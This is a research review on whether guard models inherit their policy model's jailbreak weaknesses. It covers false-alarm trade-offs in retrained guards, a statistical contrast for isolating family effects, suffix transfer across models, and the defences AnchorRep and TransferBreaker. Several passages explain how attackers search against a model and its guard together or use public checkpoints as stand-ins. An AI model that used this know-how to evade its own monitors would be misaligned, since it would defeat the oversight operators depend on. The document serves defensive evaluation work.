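| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55 |
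| As above, with added safeguards against false alarms | 88 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52 |

Karne's paper reports headline results of 0.98 and 0.89 for two versions with different training data. The version that scored 0.98 was trained on harmful requests in three wordings and ordinary harmless prompts. It flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, because all the indirectly worded prompts in its training data were labelled "unsafe". The version that scored 0.89 was also trained on harmless prompts in all three wordings, which reduced those false alarms to 1.1%.

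The better-balanced version still flagged 9.4% of harmless questions containing a word that suggests harm, such as one about how to kill a Python process. In the last version, Karne added harmless requests with such words, again in three wordings, and penalised the guard for departing from the original guard's scores on harmless text. This roughly halved the false alarms, but the guard then caught 23% of harmful requests that used persuasion, down from 36%.

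Training data can also readily create the opposite cue. Karne added 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones to the original-wording training set. The guard trained on this larger set flagged only 3.5% of the answered indirect requests. Most of the added prompts were indirect in style and all were labelled "safe", so the guard learned to treat that style as a sign of safety, even when the request was harmful.

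Karne repeated the main experiments on Llama Guard 3, with similar results. Recall on answered indirect requests rose from 5% to 99% with the harmful rewordings, and to 90% with rewordings of both kinds. The version with both kinds also flagged 30% of harmless prompts that contained harm words, a higher false-positive rate than in the main experiments.

Guards with two different bases had the same failure and improved with the same data, so their safety training examples are a more likely cause than anything specific to either base. Pretraining may still have made the cue easy to learn. The same language model wrote the training and test versions, so the gains may be partly specific to these tests. A guard could learn that model's style, although including harmless prompts from the same model makes this less useful. The improvement on the 24 other test sets was smaller, from 44% to 55% for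 the version with rewordings of both kinds.

### Room for an additional effect of the base

Karne's requests are natural rewordings that nobody optimized against Gemma or the guards. They show that a model and a guard can fail on the same request without an attacker, but they don't measure how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. Such an attacker could keep rewording a request until both failed, even if the guard had been retrained.

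The indirect versions differed from the others in framing and length as well as bluntness. They could use a fictional setting, a hypothetical question or a harmless-sounding pretext, and their median length was 46 tokens, compared with 20 for direct versions and 32 for blunt ones. Some of the effect Karne attributes to explicitness may therefore come from framing. All the requests were single messages in English.

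The text guards read only prompts, so the study doesn't show whether an output guard would miss Gemma's answers. An answer can state plainly what the request only implied, and a guard that relies on explicit wording could then catch the exchange, even when it uses the same cue as the policy model.

Even if a guard and a model share failures because they respond to the same cue, a shared base could add to the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors correlate, and substantially more so when the models come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. Those were not safety tests, but the same could be true of a guard and its policy model.

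Karne's main experiment cannot measure any effect of a shared base because it had no Gemma-based guard. Such an effect would also be hard to see in a guard as weak as Llama Guard 3, which already missed 96% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. It could be visible only in guards that catch a fair share of these requests, as WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard do.

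## Same-family and cross-family guards compared

Comparing the miss rates of a same-family guard and a cross-family guard around the same policy model doesn't by itself show whether a shared base matters, because one guard may be better for reasons unrelated to its base.

The gap also depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses. On the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when softened, Qwen3Guard's miss rate in Karne's study was 22 percentage points lower than Llama Guard 3's when each guard flagged 1% of benign prompts, and 54 points lower when each flagged 10%. At 0.1%, Qwen3Guard lost its advantage, missing all 344 requests while Llama Guard 3 missed 338. Gemma belongs to neither guard's family, so a shared family cannot explain these differences.

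The gap between two guards also depends on the task. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard had AUROCs of 0.913 and 0.897 on a decomposition task, but 0.803 and 0.634 on an injection task. An evaluator who tested a Qwen policy model only on the injection task might blame Qwen3Guard's lower score on the family it shares with the policy model.

### A contrast that isolates kinship

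The remedy is to test both guards on both policy models. Let A and B be two policy models from different families, each with a guard from its own family. Then

kinship contrast = (A's guard on A − B's guard on A) − (A's guard on B − B's guard on B)

Each term is a miss rate on the requests that that term's policy model answers. A positive contrast means guards do worse on their own family than expected from their general quality.

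Suppose A's guard misses 30% of the requests that A answers and 20% of those that B answers, while B's guard misses 40% of each. A's guard has the lower miss rate on both sets, but its advantage is 10 points on A and 20 on B. The contrast is −10 − (−20) = +10 points, which suggests inheritance, although the results on A alone would suggest the opposite.

To see what the contrast measures, let a and b be the two guards' general miss rates. Let x and y be the changes in miss rate caused by the difficulty of the requests that A and B answer, and let k be the extra misses a guard makes on its own family.

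| | On A | On B |
|---|---|---|
| A's guard | a + x + k | a + y |
| B's guard | b + x | b + y + k |

The contrast is (a − b + k) − (a − b − k), which equals 2k. Guard quality and request difficulty cancel, and the two guards' penalties, k each, remain. A contrast of 10 points therefore means a penalty of 5 points for each guard. If an unrelated guard replaces B's guard, only one penalty remains and the contrast equals k.

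The cancellation assumes that harder requests raise both guards' miss rates by the same amount. If A happens to answer requests of a kind that its guard handles badly for some other reason, such as a gap in the guard's training examples, the extra misses will look like an effect of the shared base model.

### Qwen3Guard on a Qwen model and on Gemma

Karne repeated his experiment with Qwen3-32B as the policy model. Qwen3Guard is a same-family guard for Qwen3-32B and a cross-family guard for Gemma. The guard has 8 billion parameters, so it cannot have the same weights as the 32-billion-parameter model, and the experiment tests the effect of a shared family, not a shared checkpoint. There is no Gemma-based guard, so another guard has to serve as the comparison, which measures the penalty only for Qwen3Guard.

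Qwen3-32B was more compliant than Gemma. It answered 482 of the 647 requests in indirect wording, while Gemma answered 340. Softening flipped 470 requests from refusal to an answer for Qwen3-32B and 344 for Gemma. These counts are lower bounds, because Karne counted a response as a refusal when the grader declined to label it. The table gives the share of flipped requests that each guard missed. The last column gives the contrast in percentage points, with Qwen3Guard as A's guard and the guard in that row as the comparison.

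| Guard | Missed on Qwen3-32B, of 470 | Missed on Gemma, of 344 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 293 (62.3%) | 245 (71.2%) | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 422 (89.8%) | 321 (93.3%) | −5.4 |
| WildGuard | 229 (48.7%) | 177 (51.5%) | −6.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 195 (41.5%) | 153 (44.5%) | −5.9 |

All three contrasts are negative, so Qwen3Guard did slightly better on its own family than on Gemma, relative to the other guards. If guards inherited their base model's weaknesses, we would expect the opposite. The misses were still serious, since 277 of the 293 requests that Qwen3Guard missed on Qwen3-32B received an answer that a grader rated harmful.

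The ratios of catch rates also show no sign that Qwen3Guard shares Qwen3-32B's particular blind spots. When requests were worded indirectly, Qwen3Guard caught those that Gemma refused 2.1 times as often as those Gemma answered (95% interval 1.7 to 2.6). For Qwen3-32B the ratio was 1.4, although shared blind spots should have made it larger than Gemma's. Llama Guard 3's ratio was also lower for Qwen3-32B than for Gemma, at 3.4 compared with 6.4, so the drop was not specific to the Qwen pair.

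Karne gives no intervals for Qwen3-32B. A rough interval for the WildGuard comparison runs from about −13 points to just above zero, assuming the two sets of requests are independent samples and the guards disagree equally often on both. But both sets come from the same 647 requests and must share at least 167, so they are not independent and the true interval should be narrower.

A larger problem is that the two sets differ only in which requests the policy model answered. These guards read only the prompt, so a guard gives the same verdict on a given prompt whichever policy model receives it. Qwen3-32B must have answered many requests that Gemma refused, and every guard caught those more easily than the ones Gemma answered. The gap was largest for Qwen3Guard, which missed 74% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered and 45% of those that Gemma refused, a difference of 29 points, compared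 with 16 for WildGuard.

Suppose Qwen3-32B answered all 340 of Gemma's indirect requests plus a random 142 of the 307 that Gemma refused. Qwen3Guard's miss rate would then fall by 8.5 points, Llama Guard 3's by 6.5, WildGuard's by 4.7 and gpt-oss-safeguard's by 2.4. Subtracting each of the other guards' changes from Qwen3Guard's gives contrasts of −2.0, −3.8 and −6.1, even with no family effect. The negative sign of the observed contrasts is therefore weak evidence that sharing a model family helps a guard. The counts are better evidence against a large penalty, since 10 extra points of misses on Qwen3-32B would probably have shown up, but a penalty of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

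A stricter test would use only the requests on which the policy models disagree, as Mishra and colleagues did for monitors inside a model. If Qwen3Guard inherits Qwen3-32B's weaknesses, it should miss a larger share of the requests that only Qwen3-32B answers than of those that only Gemma answers, after adjusting for how the other guards perform on the same two groups.

### Smaller comparisons

An older study, *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024), tested a Llama-2-70B guard and a Vicuna-33B guard on both of those models. In its baseline tests, a persuasion attack on Llama-2-70B kept 85% of its success with the Llama guard in place and 67% with the Vicuna guard. On Vicuna-33B, it kept 73% with the Llama guard and 59% with the Vicuna guard. The gap between the guards was about 5 points wider on Llama-2-70B than on Vicuna-33B, as inheritance predicts, which is an average same-family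 effect of between 2 and 3 points per guard.

The contrast is far too small to interpret. Mangaokar and colleagues took the prompts for this attack from an earlier paper and do not state how many there were. Even with 100 prompts, the 95% interval would extend about 20 points either side of the estimate. Both guards also have Llama ancestry, so the figures compare a model checking its own answers with a related model checking them. If Google's Gemini-Pro replaces the Vicuna guard in the calculation, the contrast is zero, and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 it is 26 points. An attack counted as successful if the response contained no listed refusal phrase, so some harmless answers may have been counted as successes.

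A comparison also can't reveal a family effect if neither guard misses any attacks. McKenzie and colleagues tested prompted Qwen3 and Gemma 2 guards around Qwen3-14B, and one ordinary attack never succeeded against either guard on the most harmful requests. The thresholds in that test allowed the system to refuse 15% of benign queries, so a stricter limit on false alarms might have left some misses to compare.

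Transfer between guards is a related question, but it doesn't involve the policy model. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images so that a multimodal guard would wrongly flag them. This worked 76% to 86% of the time on the guard they targeted, but at most 3.7% of the time on three others. The researchers attribute the drop to the guards' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers. The result concerns false alarms, and an attack that depends on fine image detail may transfer quite differently from a reworded request.

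Two further comparisons suggest that a guard's behaviour depends on more than its base. *HINTBench* (2026) tested guards on records of AI agents at work, some of which contained risks that arose without an attacker. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B and AgentDoG-Llama-8B, which share a name but have different bases, both flagged nearly everything. They caught 91% to 96% of unsafe records but passed only 7% to 14% of safe ones. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma flagged very little, passing at least 91% of safe records and catching at most 10.5% of unsafe ones. The two AgentDoG guards therefore resembled each other more than they resembled Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard 3, the guards from their respective base families. A different threshold might remove much of this difference, since it concerns how readily a guard flags anything.

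The other comparison is between two guards built on the same base, gemma-2-9b. The prompted Gemma 2 guard used by McKenzie and colleagues did better overall than ShieldGemma, which Google fine-tuned from that model. Guards on the same base can evidently differ in quality, so comparing developers' finished products will always mix the effect of the base with the effect of how each developer used it.

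### Identical safety training on different pretraining runs

The closest controlled experiment used policy models rather than guards. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three 1-billion-parameter base models for each of 25 collections of pretraining data, with the three pretrained from different random seeds. They gave every base model the same chat and safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

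Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Chang and colleagues recorded the share of coherent responses to each prompt that were not refusals, then correlated these shares between pairs of models. Because 20 samples give a noisy estimate, they divided each correlation r by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation between two halves of its own samples, adjusted for the full 20 samples. They also took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and measured how often those prompts broke the other, relative to the first.

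| What the two models have in common | Correlation | Relative success of the strongest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained checkpoint | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| The same pretraining data, separate runs | 0.811 | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 |

A shared checkpoint raised the correlation by 0.173, while shared data alone raised it by only 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 collections. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed on their own hardware. The new models agreed with the original barely more than models from separate runs on the same data agreed with each other, so the larger increase comes from sharing the trained weights, not the training recipe.

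If this holds for guards, "family" is too loose a category. A guard that differs in size or generation from its policy model was pretrained separately, even if the developer used similar data. On these figures, it would have only slightly more in common with the policy model than another developer's guard would. Qwen3Guard shows no visible penalty on Qwen3-32B, which is consistent with that expectation but doesn't establish whether a guard fine-tuned from the policy model's own checkpoint would have one.

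The table also supports the view that failures are shared across families. Even models trained on different data in separate runs had a correlation of 0.779, and the strongest prompts lost only about 8% of their success. Much of that agreement arises because some requests are easier and some jailbreak templates are stronger. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each request and each template across 1,212 prompts built from 300 requests and 91 templates, the advantage of a shared checkpoint grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Sharing a checkpoint mostly makes models more alike in which templates work with which requests.

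The pattern was different for how often models were jailbroken. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the later training examples for 19%, though the uncertainty intervals were wide. Comparing same-family and cross-family guards similarly separates a guard's general quality from the particular requests it misses.

The 0.984 figure probably overstates how much a guard and a policy model would have in common. The paired models had learned the same task from the same examples, whereas a guard learns to label text. The outcome measured was refusal, as judged by WildGuard, so a response could count as a failure without giving harmful help. WildGuard's judgments do not seem to explain the main result. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, the advantage of a shared checkpoint was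 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 under WildGuard.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies fine-tuned guards from several bases on identical data and then tested each guard on every policy model. That design would separate the effect of the base from the effects of the developer's other choices. The evaluator would fine-tune one guard from each of several model families, starting from a pretrained checkpoint that already has a chat version. All the guards would train on the same labelled examples, in the same order and with the same instructions. The examples should not include answers generated by any of the policy models, because training on a model's answers would link the guard to that model by something other than shared weights.

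Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 on the same examples, with the same settings and seeds. Training on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings removed nearly all of the gap between the two guards on the indirect requests that Gemma answered. But Gemma is unrelated to both guards, so the result doesn't show whether sharing a model family with the policy model affects a guard's performance. Testing the retrained guards with a Qwen and a Llama policy model would help test this, although the guards' earlier safety training would still differ.

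The full experiment should vary how closely the guards are related to the policy model. One guard could start from the policy model's own pretrained checkpoint, another from its chat version, and others from models of a different size or generation. If the inheritance argument is right and the results for policy models also hold for guards, the penalty should be largest for guards that share a checkpoint with the policy model and close to zero for the rest.

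The comparison also needs more than one kind of attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, 6 of 300 attempts got past the guard only under the genetic search, 55 only under rewriting by a language model, and 3 under both. The two searches had very different budgets, but using either alone would have missed most of the failures under the other. An evaluator should report the difference between same-family and cross-family guards separately for adversarial suffixes, readable rewordings and plain requests.

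### How many requests the test would need

The contrast combines four miss rates, and the sampling error of each adds to the total. If every cell holds n independent requests, the variance of the contrast is the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four cells, where p is the miss rate in a cell. To have an 80% chance of detecting a contrast of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

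n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells] / δ²

When the miss rates are near one half, each p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the sum is 1. Detecting a contrast of 10 points then takes n = 2.8² / 0.1², or 784 requests per cell and 3,136 in all. Detecting a contrast of 5 points takes four times as many. Because the contrast is the sum of both guards' penalties, 784 requests per cell would detect a penalty of 5 points per guard. For better guards, with miss rates near 10%, the sum is 0.36 and n falls to about 280 for the same 10-point contrast.

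These totals count only requests that the policy model answers. Gemma complied with 53% of indirectly worded requests, so the evaluator would have to try about 1,500 of them to get 784 answers. With bluntly worded requests, 1.9% of which Gemma answered, the evaluator would have to try about 42,000.

Fewer requests are needed if both guards get the same ones, because their misses overlap. Of Karne's 344 requests, Qwen3Guard missed 79 that WildGuard caught, and WildGuard missed 11 that Qwen3Guard caught, with each guard at its own 1% threshold. At those rates of disagreement, detecting a 10-point contrast would take about 350 answered requests per policy model, compared with about 710 if each guard had its own set.

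When an evaluator reuses the same requests across two policy models, a guard that reads only the prompt gives the same verdict for both. If the two models also answer the same requests, the contrast is zero by construction. The evaluator therefore needs policy models that disagree often enough to leave many requests that only one of them answers. Rewordings of one request do not count as independent, since a guard that misses one is likely to miss the others.

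Testing more requests cannot make up for having too few base models. With two families, even a precisely measured contrast might reflect an oddity of those two pretraining runs. Four families would give six pairs to compare, and training each guard with several seeds would show how much the contrast varies by chance alone.

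## Attacks on both models at once, and ways to separate their failures

Comparing miss rates on a fixed set of requests shows how often a guard and a policy model fail together when nobody is trying to cause this. An adaptive attacker can keep changing the input until both models fail.

### Two conditions on one input

To get a harmful answer past an input guard, the attacker needs a single prompt that meets two conditions: the policy model complies with it, and the guard labels it safe. With an output guard, the second condition applies to the answer. Transfer is one way to meet both. The attacker finds prompts that satisfy the first condition, ignores the guard, and hopes that some of them also satisfy the second. If a share t of working jailbreaks gets past the guard, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n jailbreaks gets through is

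1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's shared-prompt test, the guard missed 1.9% of the prompts that Vicuna answered harmfully. If attempts were independent, 100 such prompts would give an attacker an 85% chance of getting at least one past the guard. But they are far from independent, because a guard that flags one version of a request usually flags the next. That may be why Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search rarely got past the guard, even with hundreds of candidate prompts per request.

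An attacker can search for a jailbreak against the policy model and the guard together from the start, keeping only changes that help against both. This can succeed even if no jailbreak made for the policy model alone transfers to the guard, so a low transfer rate shows only that an attacker who ignores the guard will do badly.

### What a shared base saves the attacker

A shared base could still make the search easier. If an operator fine-tunes both the policy model and the guard from one public checkpoint and keeps their weights private, an attacker can download the checkpoint and use it as a stand-in for both. If the guard had a different base, the attacker would need a second stand-in and a prompt that works on both. Tan and colleagues found that many suffixes made on a public checkpoint still work after fine-tuning, which suggests that the checkpoint can be a useful stand-in for a private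 chat model.

If the guard's weights are public, the attacker doesn't need a related model to stand in for it. Anyone can download Llama Guard 3, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard and test prompts on the exact guard that an operator uses. A guard from a different family with public weights may therefore be easier to study than a same-family guard with private weights.

A stand-in from the same family may also be little better than one from outside it. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) made GCG suffixes on 19 open chat models and tried each model's suffixes on the others. Suffixes made on Mistral's own 7B chat model succeeded an average of 47% of the time on six of its relatives, compared with 41% for suffixes made on twelve models outside the family. The target mattered much more than the source. NeuralChat gave harmful answers to 60% to 82% of prompts, depending on the source,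 and may have answered many of the requests even without a suffix. Hermes-2, another Mistral relative, never exceeded 19%.

Very closely related models were an exception. Starling and OpenChat had almost identical internal representations. Suffixes made on OpenChat succeeded on Starling 78% of the time, about as often as suffixes made on Starling itself (75%). Suffixes from outside the family averaged 44% on Starling. A guard is unlikely to stay this similar to a chat model, because it is trained for a different task.

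Wertheizer and colleagues report a stronger family effect. For pairs of models in the same family, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91 without Hermes-2 and 0.78 with it. They excluded Hermes-2 from the main figure because suffixes transferred from it much better than to it. For pairs from different families, the correlation was −0.34, so greater similarity did not predict more transfer.

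### Attacks on guarded systems

Mangaokar and colleagues found that an attack aimed at both the policy model and its guard restored most of the success that guards had removed, whether or not the guard was related to the policy model. The attack was designed with the guard in mind, so its success was not a case of a policy-model jailbreak transferring to the guard. They also did not test Llama Guard with a Llama chat model, the pairing Meta recommends, but with Mistral, WizardLM and Falcon-based models.

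In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, an attack prepared on a stand-in system with Qwen3 guards succeeded 33% of the time against a system with Gemma 2 guards. An attack can therefore work even if it was prepared without a guard from the target's model family. The experiment does not show how much such a guard would have helped, because there is no matching figure for a stand-in with Gemma 2 guards.

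McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to tightly control access to their guards, and not to expose a guard or a closely related model through an open-weight release or a public moderation service. They also recommend making the guard meaningfully different from any model an attacker might use as a stand-in, for example by fine-tuning it on proprietary data or building it from a private pretrained model.

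A private base probably does more than proprietary fine-tuning data to separate the guard's failures from the language model's. Proprietary data changes only the fine-tuning, and many jailbreaks survive ordinary fine-tuning. A private base removes the shared checkpoint, which was the main source of extra agreement between models in Chang and colleagues' experiment. But their separately pretrained models still failed on many of the same prompts, so a private base would not remove failures that come from common cues. Few operators can afford to pretrain their own base, and outside researchers cannot easily check a guard that its developer keeps private.

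### Moving a model's representations away from another's

A developer who has to start from a public base can instead try to make the fine-tuned model respond differently from it. AnchorRep, a defence proposed by Wertheizer and colleagues, does this by training a LoRA adapter to make the model's representations of harmful prompts less like those of a second, frozen model called the anchor.

The training measures likeness with centred kernel alignment (CKA). It gives both models the same N harmful prompts and records each model's hidden state at the last token, halfway through the layers. For each model it then builds an N-by-N table whose entries are the dot products between the hidden states of every two prompts, and centres the table so that its rows and columns average zero. If K is the defended model's table and L is the anchor's, then

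CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL))

where tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The value is 1 if the two models arrange the prompts in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. If each hidden state were a single number, CKA would equal the squared correlation between the two models' lists of numbers. Rotating a model's representation has no effect on it, so the adapter has to change which prompts the model treats as alike.

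Lowering CKA on its own damaged the model's answers to harmless prompts, so the training adds four other goals:

- Move the hidden states of harmful prompts towards a refusal direction, computed in advance.
- Keep hidden states close to those of the original model, with five times as much weight on harmless and borderline prompts as on harmful ones.
- Keep the model's output probabilities on harmless and borderline prompts close to the original's.
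- For models that refuse weakly, train on written refusals as well.

The training data consists of 30 harmful prompts, 500 harmless passages and 200 harmless prompts that sound risky. It includes no jailbreaks.

Wertheizer and colleagues applied the method to five chat models and tested each with the same 2,000 prompts, made by adding GCG suffixes found on 20 source models. With the grader's verdicts checked by hand, attack success on Mistral-7B fell from 36.0% to 1.1%. The evidence for a large reduction in transfer comes from this model alone, because the other four (Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen-1.5-14B and Phi-3-medium) started between 1.1% and 2.9% and ended at 1.1% or less.

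One part of the Mistral result is directly relevant to a shared base, because the defended model is a fine-tune of the original. Of 100 suffix prompts made on Mistral, 77 worked on the original model and 3 on the defended one, according to the automated grader. The suffixes very probably came from the original model, although the main results table lists them as made on the defended one, because every target received the same prompts and a new search on the defended weights succeeded 40% of the time. As with the adapters in *TrapSuffix*, a small change in weights stopped most suffixes made on the public checkpoint.

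### AnchorRep under adaptive attack

An attacker who has the defended weights can use them directly to search for jailbreaks. The table shows each attack's success rate, in percent, on 100 requests before and after the defence.

| Attack | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna | Qwen-1.5 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | 2 → 2 | 76 → 40 | 86 → 54 | 42 → 10 | 54 → 42 |
| Changes to the numbers that encode tokens | 68 → 40 | 82 → 40 | 94 → 88 | 90 → 86 | 60 → 52 |
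| Genetic search for readable prompts | 4 → 0 | 76 → 2 | 48 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 76 → 64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 50 → 0 | 76 → 66 | 54 → 40 | 20 → 18 | 48 → 38 |
| Rewriting that explores several branches | 50 → 42 | 58 → 58 | 70 → 56 | 14 → 12 | 48 → 48 |

The defence reduced attack success in 21 of the 25 cases and increased it in none, but many attacks still worked. It helped least against branching rewriting, where average success fell from 48% to 43%. Wertheizer and colleagues explain that a change of meaning need not involve the part of the representation that the training alters. Rewordings are also the attacks that guards and policy models are most likely to miss for the same reasons, so this defence leaves much of that shared weakness in place.

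The experiments give weaker support to the proposed mechanism than to the defence as a whole. When Wertheizer and colleagues removed the CKA term on Mistral and kept the other goals, transfer fell to zero, even though CKA on harmful prompts was 0.58, compared with 0.28 in the final version. The other goals were therefore enough to stop the suffixes. Removing the term did increase refusals of harmless but risky-sounding prompts in a benchmark called OR-Bench, which rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 in the final version. Wertheizer and colleagues say the term limits the effects of the rest of the training, but it did so only within a narrow range of weights. Refusals rose by 76 points with about a quarter of the final version's weight, and by 49 points with twice that version's weight.

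### What AnchorRep costs, and whether it would suit a guard

Training AnchorRep takes 15 to 30 minutes on one 48 GB GPU, and the adapter adds no computation once the developer merges it into the model. Refusals on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests, rose by 4 to 6 points for Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen, and fell for Llama-3 and Phi-3. On a second such benchmark, Vicuna's refusals rose by nearly 13 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 1.5 points. Circuit Breakers, an older defence, did as well as AnchorRep against transferred suffixes on Mistral, at 1.0%, but it garbled 22% of the model's answers on OR-Bench, while AnchorRep garbled none.

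Most of the effort may go into finding settings that work. Wertheizer and colleagues developed the method over about 300 training runs, and the weight on CKA must be tuned separately for each model. On Llama-3, measuring CKA one layer earlier raised attack success from 0% to 2% up to 13% to 22%, depending on the source of the suffixes.

Wertheizer and colleagues did not apply AnchorRep to a guard. They used guard models only as graders, with WildGuard deciding borderline cases. To adapt the method, a developer would replace the refusal direction with one that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones, and could use the policy model, the public base, or both as anchors. On Llama-3, training with two anchors at once reduced transfer to between 0.1% and 0.6%, although earlier attempts with several anchors had been unstable.

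This training is particularly risky for a guard because it rearranges the model's representation of harmful prompts, which the guard needs for its verdict. A policy model can lose some detail about a harmful request and still refuse it, but a guard that lost the same detail might miss more plain harmful requests or put them in the wrong harm category. A developer would therefore have to measure the guard's miss rate on plain harmful requests again after the training.

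### Training on attacks made on the public base

Another defence is to make attacks on the public base and train the fine-tuned model to handle them correctly. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on speech recognition, where many organisations fine-tune a public model for their own language and keep the result private. The attacker uses the public model to compute faint noise, then adds it to a recording to spoil the private model's transcript. The word error rate measures the damage. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100% if the transcript contains many added words.

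Across four public models and three languages, this noise raised the average word error rate of ordinary fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. When Nafez and colleagues increased the Polish fine-tuning data for two of the models from 30 hours to 1,000, the error rate under attack fell by only 4 or 5 points, to about 82%. This suggests that a developer's proprietary data may not be enough to separate a guard from its base. The comparison is limited, though, because these models transcribed speech both before and after fine-tuning, whereas a guard learns a new task.

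The usual defence, adversarial training, computes noise on the model in training and updates it as the model changes. Nafez and colleagues compute it on the fixed public base. For small noise of size ε, they approximate the two training losses as follows:

- standard adversarial training: loss on clean audio + ε · ‖g‖
- training on base-made noise: loss on clean audio + ε · (g · u)

Here g is the gradient of the fine-tuned model's loss, which shows how sensitive the model is to each change in the audio, and u is the direction that does the most damage to the base model. Suppose g is (3, 4), u is (1, 0), and ‖g‖ is ordinary length. Standard training has to reduce the whole length of g, which is 5, while training on base-made noise only has to reduce its component along u, which is 3. The second task is easier, but it leaves the model sensitive to changes in the other direction.

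The full method, TransferBreaker, adds two components. The first computes some of the training noise from the base and the fine-tuned model together, to protect against attackers who have a better stand-in for the fine-tuned model than the base. The second keeps the fine-tuned model's representation of noisy audio close to the base's representation of the clean recording. AnchorRep instead pushes representations away from another model's, so a fine-tuned model can resist attacks made on its base without becoming less like the base in general.

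The table shows average word error rates in percent for Polish and Portuguese on three of the public models. In the last column, the attacker knows the defence and trains a stand-in on different data with the full method.

| Training | Clean audio | Noise made on the public base | Noise made on the attacker's stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13 | 91 | – |
| Standard adversarial training | 17 | 38 | 45 |
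| Base-made noise only | 15 | 23 | 57 |
| TransferBreaker | 16 | 24 | 43 |

Training only on noise computed on the base model protected best against attacks from the base and worst against the informed attacker. The full method protected almost as well against attacks from the base and did slightly better than standard adversarial training against the informed attacker, though its error rate there was still 43%. When Nafez and colleagues computed the noise on the defended models, the full method and standard adversarial training did equally well, with error rates of 54% to 62%.

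Across all four models and three languages, TransferBreaker reduced the average error rate under attacks crafted on the base model from 92.6% to 27.8%. However, the error rate on clean audio rose from 16.4% to 18.9%, and training was much slower. For the medium-sized Whisper model, one pass over 30 hours of Polish speech took 5.2 hours, compared with 0.42 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.9 for standard adversarial training. The trained model runs at its usual speed.

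Nafez and colleagues did not test language models or guards. For a guard, the equivalent would be to find jailbreaks on the public base model or its chat version, label them unsafe, and add them to the guard's training data. This would prepare the guard for prompts that transfer from the policy model, but not necessarily for prompts optimized against a guard, because a chat model and a guard have different tasks.

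Text attacks also take more computation to produce. Nafez and colleagues used ten steps to compute the noise for each training recording, while Wertheizer and colleagues used 500 for each suffix. Each of those 500 steps also compares many candidate strings. A developer could reuse a fixed collection of suffixes, but the guard might learn to recognise only those. If the collection included readable rewordings, the developer would also need harmless requests in the same style, because Karne's retrained guards raised many false alarms when every indirectly worded example was labelled "unsafe".
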